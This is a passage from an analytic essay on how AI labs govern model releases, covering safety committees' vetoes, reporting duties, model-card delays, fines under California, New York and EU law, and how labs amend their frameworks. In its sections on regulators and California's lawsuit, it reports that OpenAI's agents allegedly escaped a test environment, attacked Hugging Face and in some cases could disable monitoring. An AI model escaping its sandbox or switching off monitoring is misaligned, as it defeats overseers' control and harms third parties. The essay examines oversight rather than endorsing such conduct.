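| One adviser; executive overrides half of objections | 60 | 5 |

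A lab whose executive often overrides its safety adviser would release three times as many dangerous models as it would if the same adviser had a binding vote. This assumes that the executive is equally likely to override correct and mistaken objections. An executive who mostly overrode mistaken objections would release fewer dangerous models than this, and one who overrode objections to the most profitable models might release more.

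A committee with a veto can block many of the dangerous models that the executive would release. If an equally able reviewer independently checked every model the executive wanted to release, the share of dangerous models released would fall from 0.60 to 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.12. If that reviewer checked one release in four, the share would be 0.60 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.48. The SSC's value therefore depends heavily on how many of the releases it examines.

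Extra vetoes also hold back safe models, and the number held back for each dangerous model stopped rises quickly. If 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, going from one veto to two stops 8 more dangerous models and blocks about 86 more safe ones, or roughly 11 for each dangerous model stopped. A third veto stops only 1.6 more dangerous models and blocks another 77 safe ones, or about 48 for each. Forty-eight short delays could be worth accepting to prevent a catastrophe, but not to prevent minor harm. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) also counts the hours that committee members spend on decisions as a drawback.

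Their earlier paper, *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), argues that enough reviewers in the right arrangement could in theory eliminate error if their decisions were better than random, and that only cost would prevent this. That is much too optimistic for a lab where every reviewer reads the same report.

Suppose that in 15 of every 100 dangerous models the testers miss the danger, and every reviewer who reads their reassuring report approves the model. Each reviewer also independently approves about 5.9 percent of the other 85 by mistake. Each reviewer still wrongly passes 20 models in total. But when both must approve a release, about 15.3 get through (15 + 85 × 0.059²), compared with 4 when their errors were fully independent. Adding more reviewers who read the same report cannot bring the number below 15.

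OpenAI's process has this weakness. The SAG reads the staff's reports, the chief executive gets the SAG's recommendation and reasons, and company leaders brief the SSC on the safety evaluations. The framework allows the SAG to seek independent expert opinions on the evidence, and provides for outside testing in some cases when it is "available and feasible". Requiring one separate test would probably do more than adding another committee to read the existing results.

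### The Deployment Safety Board, 2021–2023

The best-documented failure of an aggregation rule in this field predates both the SAG and the SSC, so it doesn't show how OpenAI's current committees behave.

In a 2023 response to the UK government, Microsoft said that it and OpenAI had set up processes in 2021 for a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. The companies jointly defined capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models reviewed.

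In 2022, however, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the joint board's clearance. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes an April 2026 New Yorker account by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. Microsoft reportedly ran the test against OpenAI's advice. Both accounts can be true, since the joint board could have missed this test and still reviewed GPT-4 before its public launch in 2023.

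Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that no one told OpenAI's board Microsoft had skipped the review until an employee mentioned it to an outside director in a hallway after a long board meeting. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception and toxicity* says that Altman had attended the meeting but had not shared the information.

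Microsoft denied to The New York Times in 2024 that the Indian tests had used GPT-4. It then acknowledged that they had included an early version of the model, which the joint board had not reviewed beforehand. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed allegations in the account of Altman's removal.

The test came up again in May 2026, when Musk's lawyers called former OpenAI safety employee Rosie Campbell as a witness, as Piedmont Exedra reported. Campbell didn't think the model itself had posed a huge risk, but she thought the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own lab, xAI.

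Campbell's point about precedent is persuasive. Nobody has documented serious harm from the Indian test, but the joint board existed to judge the risk of harm before users saw the model. If Microsoft could skip the board whenever a test seemed harmless, it was making alone a judgement that the two companies had agreed to make together.

The episode also shows that joint consent works only when neither party can act alone, as with a safe deposit box that needs two keys. The written rule required both companies to agree, but Microsoft had a working copy of the model and a search engine to put it in, so it could release the model alone, and on this occasion it did. In the illustrative arithmetic, going from two required approvals to one raises the number of dangerous models released from 4 in 100 to 36. An analyst who finds a joint approval rule should therefore check who has the technical means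 to deploy the model, and whether the system requires a second authorization.

### Whether a committee has blocked a release over executives' wishes

There appears to be no public record of a safety committee or board at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind stopping a release that executives still wanted.

The closest evidence is Kolter's trial testimony in May 2026 that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Lopatto and Field also reported the two requests in The Verge. According to Not For Private Gain, which cites the transcript, Kolter added that the SSC had met no pushback when it used its authority. In November 2025 he had declined to tell O'Brien whether the SSC had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

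This is good evidence that the SSC has affected the timing of OpenAI's model releases, because Kolter is a named participant who gave a specific number under oath. But he had some interest in presenting his committee as effective, and the reported testimony doesn't identify the models, the dates or the length of the delays.

The executives' compliance with the SSC's request is much weaker evidence that the SSC can prevail in a conflict. They may have complied because they knew the SSC could order a halt, in which case the veto worked without anyone having to use it. They may also have agreed that the models weren't ready, and would have accepted the same request from a committee with no formal power.

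Other delays don't prove that a veto was used, because executives can postpone a launch themselves. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed the release of a downloadable model to run more safety tests. The OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) attributes the decision to the company and doesn't mention a committee. A coder should record this as a safety delay, not as a veto. To show that a veto had held, the coder would need a dated request from the SSC and a message from the same week in which an executive argued for launching anyway.

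## What decision-makers and outsiders are told

A safety committee can delay a model's release only if it hears about the model in time, which depends on the lab's information rules. A report must arrive before a release to inform that decision, but a later one can still expose what went wrong, and the lab may respond by changing the model or its next launch. Reports of either kind can also give staff or outsiders grounds to object.

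The table shows the main duties in three labs' published policies.

| Link | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers to reviewers | Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) before release | Experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months | Assessment before the first external release |
| Reviewers to executives | Recommendation and reasons; no deadline | Draft and internal feedback before approval | Not stated |
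| Executives to board | Reports when the board committee asks | Decision, report and feedback "promptly" after approval | Not stated |
| Lab to staff | Summary on request; no deadline | Final Risk Reports; no deadline | Not stated |
| Lab to government | Incidents, within legal deadlines | Separate legal compliance documents | "Aim to share" some serious risks |
| Lab to public | System card at launch | System card at launch, plus Risk Reports | Model card; fuller report later |

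Few of the internal reporting duties have a deadline in days, and none has its own penalty for lateness. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a missed report is a possible breach of company policy, and both companies promise to investigate and correct such breaches. A missed report doesn't automatically stop a release at either company, whereas at Google DeepMind it would if the model had passed a threshold.

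### From testers to executives

OpenAI's testers put their results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) should read them. For a model past a threshold, a Safeguards Report should also cover the remaining risk and notable limitations in the evidence. OpenAI sets no minimum time for reading either report, so staff could deliver one the evening before a launch and still comply. If no report arrives, the chief executive can decide without the SAG. But the company must document the reports and the SAG's reasoning, so the board could later discover what was missing.

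In the first version of the framework, OpenAI had its preparedness team send the SAG regular reports on the latest evidence. The second version ties the main reports to deployments, so the SAG may hear less about dangers that arise between launches, such as during training.

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 shows that a duty to test achieves little without enough time. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing had begun, according to a Washington Post report republished by Sun Journal. An anonymous source told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* quotes a preparedness team member who acknowledged that the schedule had "squeezed" the tests and said the company was rethinking its approach. In Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*, OpenAI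 replied that the launch had been stressful for its safety team but that the company had not cut corners.

Both accounts could be accurate if the team ran every planned test but had no time to follow up on odd results. The evidence for the compressed schedule is good because a company representative confirmed it. There is no public evidence that the testers missed a dangerous ability, and OpenAI's system card later rated the model's overall risk as medium.

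Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that in 2024 it finished its evaluations three days after the required three-month interval because staff were improving their methods. The company disclosed the lapse and extended the interval to six months. This response was lenient, but sensible if the extra days improved the tests. A deadline for finishing tests can encourage rushed work. A minimum review period before launch would protect the testers' time, but none of the three labs' frameworks appears to set one.

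In Anthropic's current process, colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft Risk Report, and their feedback goes to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer along with the draft. After approval, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) also receive the feedback, so a manager can't easily present a disputed conclusion as unanimous.

Google DeepMind's framework doesn't describe this link, but Google (2026) reports that a forum called Launch Review approves the lab's model releases. Launch Review may be the "governance function" that the framework refers to but doesn't identify.

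### From executives to the board

In November 2022 OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Helen Toner, a director at the time, disclosed this in a May 2024 podcast (Fortune, 2024). She also alleged that CEO Sam Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes (South China Morning Post, *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*).

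Toner had voted to dismiss Altman and had reason to defend that decision, but is also a first-hand witness to what the board knew about ChatGPT. Managers may have thought the launch too minor to mention, since ChatGPT was a research preview built on a family of models that developers could already use. If so, the episode is a good argument against letting managers decide which launches the board should hear about. It doesn't show that telling the board would have changed the release, because the directors might have approved it anyway.

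OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework a year later. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "will be given visibility into processes" and can require reports from executives. This is mostly a right to ask for information, which helps only if directors know there is something to ask about. Practice may be better than the text, since Zico Kolter's testimony about the SSC's requests for data suggests that executives now tell the committee about important models in advance.

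Anthropic's executives must send their decision and the Risk Report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but normally only after giving their approval. The directors therefore learn of a decision in time to reverse it, but perhaps too late to shape it. Decisions that depend heavily on rivals' conduct are an exception and need approval from both the board and the trust. Anthropic also briefs the trust regularly, and since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report.

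Google has an AGI Futures Council, which includes senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. The council complements the launch forums, but it is unclear from Google's description whether it sees test results before a release.

### What staff can see and where they can complain

OpenAI employees can request a summary of a model's test results and the SAG's recommendation. They can compare the recommendation with what the company did, which may reveal that executives overruled the SAG. But OpenAI has no deadline for answering, so the summary could arrive after the launch. The framework also doesn't require OpenAI to tell staff that a review is under way. No public record shows how often employees use this right, so a coder should mark the frequency of use as "unknown".

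Anthropic promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and minimally redacted ones with all staff who have regular clearance, without their having to ask. Because these are final reports, most readers see them after the executives have decided. Employees with the unredacted version can compare it with the public one and object if the company has removed something important.

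Both labs also have formal channels for complaints. Any OpenAI employee can use the company's Raising Concerns Policy to report a possible violation of the framework or a problem with how the company carries it out. The framework doesn't specify who investigates or require a report to the board.

Anthropic's rules for reporting violations are more detailed. Staff can report anonymously and choose among recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the scaling officer. If the complaint is about that officer, the recipients must include a director. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not, and prompt notice of any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. In February 2026 Anthropic added a way to make informal inquiries, which should help employees who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation.

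California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, fills part of the gap in OpenAI's text. It requires large developers to let employees who work on safety risks report serious dangers anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates and normally inform its officers and directors every quarter.

### Reports to regulators

The same law gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Missing these deadlines can lead to fines.

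Under OpenAI's incident response plan, staff investigate an event, decide whether the law requires a report, and submit any required report by the state's deadline. The time limit starts only when the company discovers the incident, so when a report is due depends on the company's monitoring.

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped while nobody at OpenAI knew what was happening. The reporting duty might not have applied at all, because most of the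 incidents it covers involve injury, death or catastrophic harm.

Regulators may also struggle to get information when they ask for it. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. A court has yet to decide the case.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give officials a report on each of the most capable models, and must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Google DeepMind's own framework is looser, because it makes informing governments an aim rather than a requirement.

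### When the public gets a model card

A model card or system card is usually the first detailed account outsiders get of a lab's safety tests. In three prominent cases, labs published the card weeks or months after releasing the model.

| Model | Launch | Card | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
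| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

Google told reporters on 2 April 2025 that a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was "forthcoming", but had not published it a week later (Fortune, 2025). When the card came out, it was six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager", while Google said any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate" (Fortune, 2025). Google published a longer report in late June. In August, British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust, and Google replied that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model (Fortune, 2025).

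Part of this dispute was about what counts as a release. Google had labelled the model a preview and planned to publish the detailed report when the 2.5 series became generally available. But the public could already use the preview, so the label did little to reduce the risk of misuse.

Google also changed its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) after publication. In the original introduction, Google promised regular reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". After the 9 May update, the introduction no longer contained that promise. An analyst should therefore save the first version of each card.

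xAI launched Grok 4 with no card at all. TechCrunch reported that month that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticized the omission. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, responded that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. As with Gemini, executives may have seen results that outsiders couldn't.

Labs now generally publish sooner. OpenAI's governance framework commits it to giving details of its assessments in system cards or other reports when a model launches. OpenAI also checks every six months whether the fuller report on its most capable models needs an update. Anthropic issues system cards with its models and Risk Reports on a separate schedule. Google published a card with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and xAI did the same with Grok 4.1.

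Voluntary practice matters less than it did because California's law requires a report by the time a developer deploys a new frontier model. The law counts most third-party access as deployment, so a developer probably could not delay the report by calling a public launch a preview.

### Whether disclosure has changed a release

The best evidence that information rules have an effect comes from those that inform decision-makers before they decide. Kolter testified that the SSC's requests for data had delayed models. Executives knew that the SSC could also halt a release, so the information rule did not cause these delays alone. But without the right to demand data, the committee would have had to use that power without enough information or not use it at all.

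Public exposure after the fact has had less effect on releases. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 all stayed available while their system or model cards were missing, though criticism may have led the labs to publish the cards sooner.

Two events in 2026 look more promising but don't establish a link. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a US senator wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in August demanding information about their security, and that OpenAI announced a delay to its model Astra the next day. The incidents that prompted the letter are a likelier cause of the delay than the letter. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed its next model in November amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates, but the timing alone doesn't show that the criticism caused the delay.

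Exposure has had clearer effects on how labs work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring to more training and testing. That could affect future releases, although a victim's warning led to the change, not a routine disclosure.

No public case shows an employee at these labs using a test summary or an internal complaint to stop a release. These channels may still be useful, since successful complaints might stay confidential, but current evidence doesn't justify crediting the channels with changing a release.

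### The paperwork objection

Critics of disclosure rules argue that the rules reward labs for writing documents, whether or not their models become safer. The Gemini card was too thin to be useful, but a longer document isn't necessarily better. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than 60 pages to the risk of misalignment. Writing it takes time from people who could be testing models, and they may record fewer doubts if they expect colleagues or courts to read them.

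In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that for 11 months its filters against bioweapons help had not covered conversations between contractors and its models (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The gap affected 133 million exchanges. Anthropic already had a rule on maintaining its protections, but outsiders had no way to know about the gap until the company reported it. Other rules have the same problem. A board can't enforce a ban on releasing models with weak safeguards unless somebody tells it how well the safeguards work.

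This supports disclosure, but mainly disclosure that someone can verify. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, received a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reader with only the public version would have found it harder to reach that judgement.

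METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it assessed. Anthropic's written procedure for required outside reviews is faster. The reviewer gets the report within a week of the board receiving it and is asked to comment publicly within 30 days, but those comments can still come after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews completed before the board's own review. For a model past a threshold, a firmer rule would delay the release until the board had received the outside review and had a fixed number of days to read it.

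## Rewards and penalties for releasing or delaying

A lab that releases a model before its reviewers have finished can start selling it sooner. Payoff rules can offset that gain, for example through fines, legal liability, or the terms of staff pay and shares. Market pressure also rewards speed, but it isn't a rule that someone adopted and could repeal. An analyst can classify a reward or penalty by checking whether a person or body could change it by amending a document.

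| Who | Effect of delaying a release | Source | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Loses the new model's sales in the meantime | Market | Nobody directly |
| Lab | May lose customers or investors to a faster rival | Market | Nobody directly |
| Lab | Avoids a fine if the release would have broken its own safety framework | Rule | Legislatures |
| Lab | Limits its liability for harm the model might do | Rule | Legislatures and courts |
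| Lab | May face an antitrust claim if it agreed on the delay with rivals | Rule | Congress and courts |
| Executives and staff with shares | May see their shares lose value | Both | The board, which can change who gets shares and when |
| Employee who objects to a launch | May lose influence or a job | Both | Managers and legislatures |
| Anthropic trustee | No direct financial effect | Rule | Whoever can amend the trust's terms |

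Delaying a release can cost a lab a lot of revenue. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, or $4.17 billion a month. If a new model would raise sales by 5 percent, a modest figure chosen for illustration, each month of delay would cost about $208 million. EconoTimes also reports that revenue had not grown for two months and that the quarter was nearly 20 percent below the company's projections, which gives managers another reason to want a launch.

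Employees who own shares feel some of this pressure themselves. A water guard who earns a share of the harvest has a reason to protect the canal, and an employee with shares has a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company. But much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders and wouldn't reduce the employee's wealth. Since Anthropic's listing in November, its staff have also been able to see, on the same day, how a delay affects the share price.

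Two rules weaken this link at the top of Anthropic. The trustees have no stake in the company, and the company, as a public benefit corporation, must also weigh the interests of people it affects, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) notes. Directors therefore have a legal basis for approving a delay that costs shareholders money, though this duty doesn't require it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

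Until May 2024, OpenAI used equity to discourage former employees from criticizing it. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that OpenAI expected departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and that the agreement barred them from acknowledging it existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the promise could lose vested equity, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left without signing and expected to lose a stake he estimated at about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

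The clause was a payoff rule that enforced an information rule. It discouraged the people best placed to tell outsiders how a release decision had been made from speaking, but it couldn't hold back a release.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel vested equity, and it released them from the promise unless it was mutual. Even if OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity, the clause was a rule in use as long as departing staff signed because they believed the threat.

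That withdrawal was OpenAI's own decision, but *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, now sets a limit that the company cannot revoke. A developer may not use a contract to stop employees who manage critical safety risks from reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way even without the report.

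The protection doesn't cover reports to journalists or the public, so the act doesn't by itself outlaw a contract that forbids public criticism but allows protected reports. The protection also excludes contractors, because lawmakers removed them from the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

### The 20 percent compute pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would use 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to work on aligning AI systems much smarter than humans. It set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike. The pledge resembled a payoff rule because it would have made safety research easier for the people doing it, who otherwise had to compete with product teams for chips.

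Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never came close to getting that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

A breach would have been hard to prove, because OpenAI hadn't specified how much computing power the team would get each year. It could have given the team 5 percentage points a year or left nearly everything to the fourth year. It also hadn't set a penalty or named anyone to check the allocation. The four years run until July 2027, but the team no longer exists, and OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework doesn't reserve any share of computing power for safety work. There is no public evidence that the shortfall changed a release date.

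### Fines in California, New York and the EU

| Law | Largest fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission has had the power to fine since August 2026 |

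The two state laws apply these fines to developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to publish a required document or report an incident, that misleads people about its risks, or that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Neither law makes releasing a dangerous model an offence in itself. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for operating without a registration.

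New York is preparing to enforce its law. It opened a registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit a week later. An Illinois law takes effect in 2027.

Both states had considered much larger fines. California cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Legislature's analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that New York reduced its limits from $10 million and $30 million.

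The largest state fine is tiny beside a lab's revenue:

- OpenAI: $50 billion / 12 = $4.17 billion a month, and $3 million / $4.17 billion = 0.07 percent, or about half an hour's revenue.
- Anthropic: $81 billion / 12 = $6.75 billion a month, and $3 million / $6.75 billion = 0.04 percent, or about 20 minutes' revenue.

The Anthropic figure comes from Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. Both figures project recent sales over a year, which can be unreliable. For example, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected earlier reports that had put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $70 billion. If we instead use the $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz gives for Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, the fine would still be only about 0.05 percent of an average month's revenue.

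The EU fine is far larger. Three percent of a $50 billion turnover would be $1.5 billion, or 36 percent of a month's revenue at OpenAI. However, the EU uses turnover from the previous financial year, which lowers the fine for a fast-growing company. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion a year at the start of 2026, including $9 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI's 2025 turnover was therefore probably below $21 billion, which would limit a fine imposed in 2026 to about $630 million, or 15 percent of its current monthly revenue.

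A fine deters a purely profit-seeking company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. In the earlier example, releasing a month early was worth $208 million. Even if the company were sure to pay a $3 million fine, it would take about 70 such fines to cancel that gain. The EU's $630 million fine would be enough if the company thought it had at least a one-in-three chance of paying the full amount. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which would affect a release more directly than any fine.

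### California's suit against OpenAI

California's first major case against a lab over loss of control relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on SB 53's fines. The state's Attorney General sued OpenAI's Foundation and its company on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies.

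Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking court orders to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance, $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, repayment of money OpenAI improperly obtained, and the surrender of profits from the violations. The total fine depends on what the court counts as a violation. The complaint mentions more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents. If the court counted 80 violations by each of two defendants, the fine would be $400,000. If it instead counted each misled customer, and there were 100,000 of them, the fine would be $500 million.

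The court orders could matter more than the money, and SB 53 doesn't let the attorney general seek them. A lab can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but an order to change how it tests models would be a choice rule enforced by a court. Because the case is about testing, it would affect releases mainly by slowing the work that precedes them.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab had identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published since the attack. Boone notes that the state uses some of OpenAI's own disclosures against it in the complaint, including one about agents that could disable monitoring. Other labs may conclude that publishing less is safer. But concealment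 is also risky, because the state also accuses OpenAI of publicly disclosing only 27 of the incidents.

### A possible penalty on slowing down

An antitrust suit filed on 18 September 2026 could make it more expensive for AI labs to slow development. Four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of other subscribers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their central claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. The main evidence is a 12 September essay in which Dario Amodei called for cooperation on slowing down, along with supportive public replies from the other labs' leaders that day.

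A court would have to find that the companies made an agreement, and public replies to an essay are weak evidence of one. But if the plaintiffs won, they could recover three times their losses under US antitrust law. That risk alone may lead company lawyers to discourage talks with rivals about delays.

The plaintiffs don't object to a lab that slows down on its own. This legally safest option is also the most costly commercially, because the lab can lose customers to rivals that don't slow down. Huamani quotes a July statement in which senior staff at several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as showing that the company won't slow its overall pace alone, although it did delay one model in November.

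Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering some safety discussions. Altman replied that the labs didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has said there is "no world" in which he would support exempting the companies. The government could in principle change this payoff rule, but Congress may not want to.

### Safety frameworks without penalties

None of the frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind appears to set a specific penalty for breaching it. OpenAI promises only unspecified "corrective action", and Google DeepMind requires reviewers' approval before a model's release but sets no penalty for releasing it without that approval.

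Under the strict grammar, the clauses in these frameworks are norms. SB 53 now adds an external "or else" to some of them, since a large developer can be liable for breaking its own framework. But the developer also writes the framework, so it can reduce its liability by replacing "will" with "aim to". Which document counts may also matter. OpenAI has both its Preparedness Framework and the governance framework it published to explain its legal compliance, and breaching the first might not bring a fine if the law applies only to the second.

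Any fine would also fall on the company, not on the executive who approved the release. A board could penalize executives personally by adopting a rule to recover pay connected to a release that broke the safety framework. Nasdaq already requires listed companies, which now include Anthropic, to recover bonuses that executives received because of accounting errors. A similar rule for safety breaches would give executives a personal reason to follow the framework, but also a reason to deny breaches, so someone else would have to decide whether one had occurred.

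### Reputation, staff and customers as punishment

A lab can suffer for a breach even if no written rule sets a penalty. Journalists may expose it, employees may leave, and customers may buy from someone else. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* lists lost goodwill alongside fines as a risk of not complying with SB 53. Lost goodwill could cost a lab more than the fines. If 1 percent of OpenAI's revenue moved to rivals for a year, it would lose $500 million, more than 160 times New York's largest fine.

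OpenAI's exit agreements are good evidence for this view, because the company dropped the threat within days without an order from any court or regulator. The compute pledge is evidence against it. Two senior researchers left, one complained publicly, and the press covered the shortfall, but OpenAI dissolved the team instead of supplying the chips. The outcomes probably differed because anyone could read the exit terms and OpenAI gave up little by withdrawing them. Outsiders couldn't measure the team's share of computing power, and honouring the pledge would have taken chips away from products.

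Most safety breaches are more like the second case, since they happen inside the lab and are expensive to fix. Customers also have little reason to react to a danger that falls mainly on other people. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew from just over $40 billion in late August, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, to about $50 billion by the end of September. Any customers who left because of the attack were too few to stop that growth. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to models that users disliked and to the appeal of OpenAI's Astra, which suggests that customers respond more to how well a model works than to safety breaches.

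Resignations in protest can even make the next breach easier. Each one harms the lab once, but leaves it with one fewer employee who would object.

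## Who can rewrite the rules

A lab that finds one of its safety rules too burdensome can follow it anyway, break it or rewrite it. Ostrom would call rewriting it a collective-choice decision, which has its own rules. Choice rules set out who may propose a change, aggregation rules set out who must agree to it, and information rules set out whether the lab owes outsiders notice or reasons.

A safety rule holds back a release only if obeying it costs the lab less than either breaking or amending it. In the earlier illustration, a month's delay cost OpenAI $208 million. Suppose breaking the rule would cost $300 million in expected fines and lost trust, while amending it would cost $20 million in staff time and bad publicity. A lab that cared only about money would amend the rule. It would do the same if a breach cost $3 billion, so tougher penalties achieve little if amendment stays cheap.

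### Amendment procedures at three labs

The table covers only what each lab has written into its own framework.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | Not stated | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Not stated |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Not stated |
| Who approves | Chief executive or designee | Board | Not stated |
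| Public notice | No deadline | On or before the day the change takes effect | No deadline |
| Explanation | Not required | A record of the differences | Not required |
| Waiting period before a release | None | None | None |

OpenAI amends its Preparedness Framework through the same process it uses to approve releases. The SAG reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. One person can therefore relax a rule and then approve the model that the old rule would have held back, unless the board steps in.

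At Anthropic, executives propose an amendment, but the board has to approve it after consulting the trust. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 version, quotes the same amendment clause, so that clause governed both of the amendments described below. The trust can't block a change, but it now elects most of the board, which can.

Google DeepMind's framework doesn't appear to name anyone who approves a revision. Senior managers presumably do so under their ordinary authority.

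None of the three labs has to wait before relying on a rule it has changed, so a lab could loosen a safeguard one day and release a model under the new wording the next.

### May 2025: which thieves count

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote about theft by its own staff. The footnote was in the security standard, one half of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the protections Anthropic required once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass killing. The security standard covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

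| | Insiders the standard did not have to stop |
|---|---|
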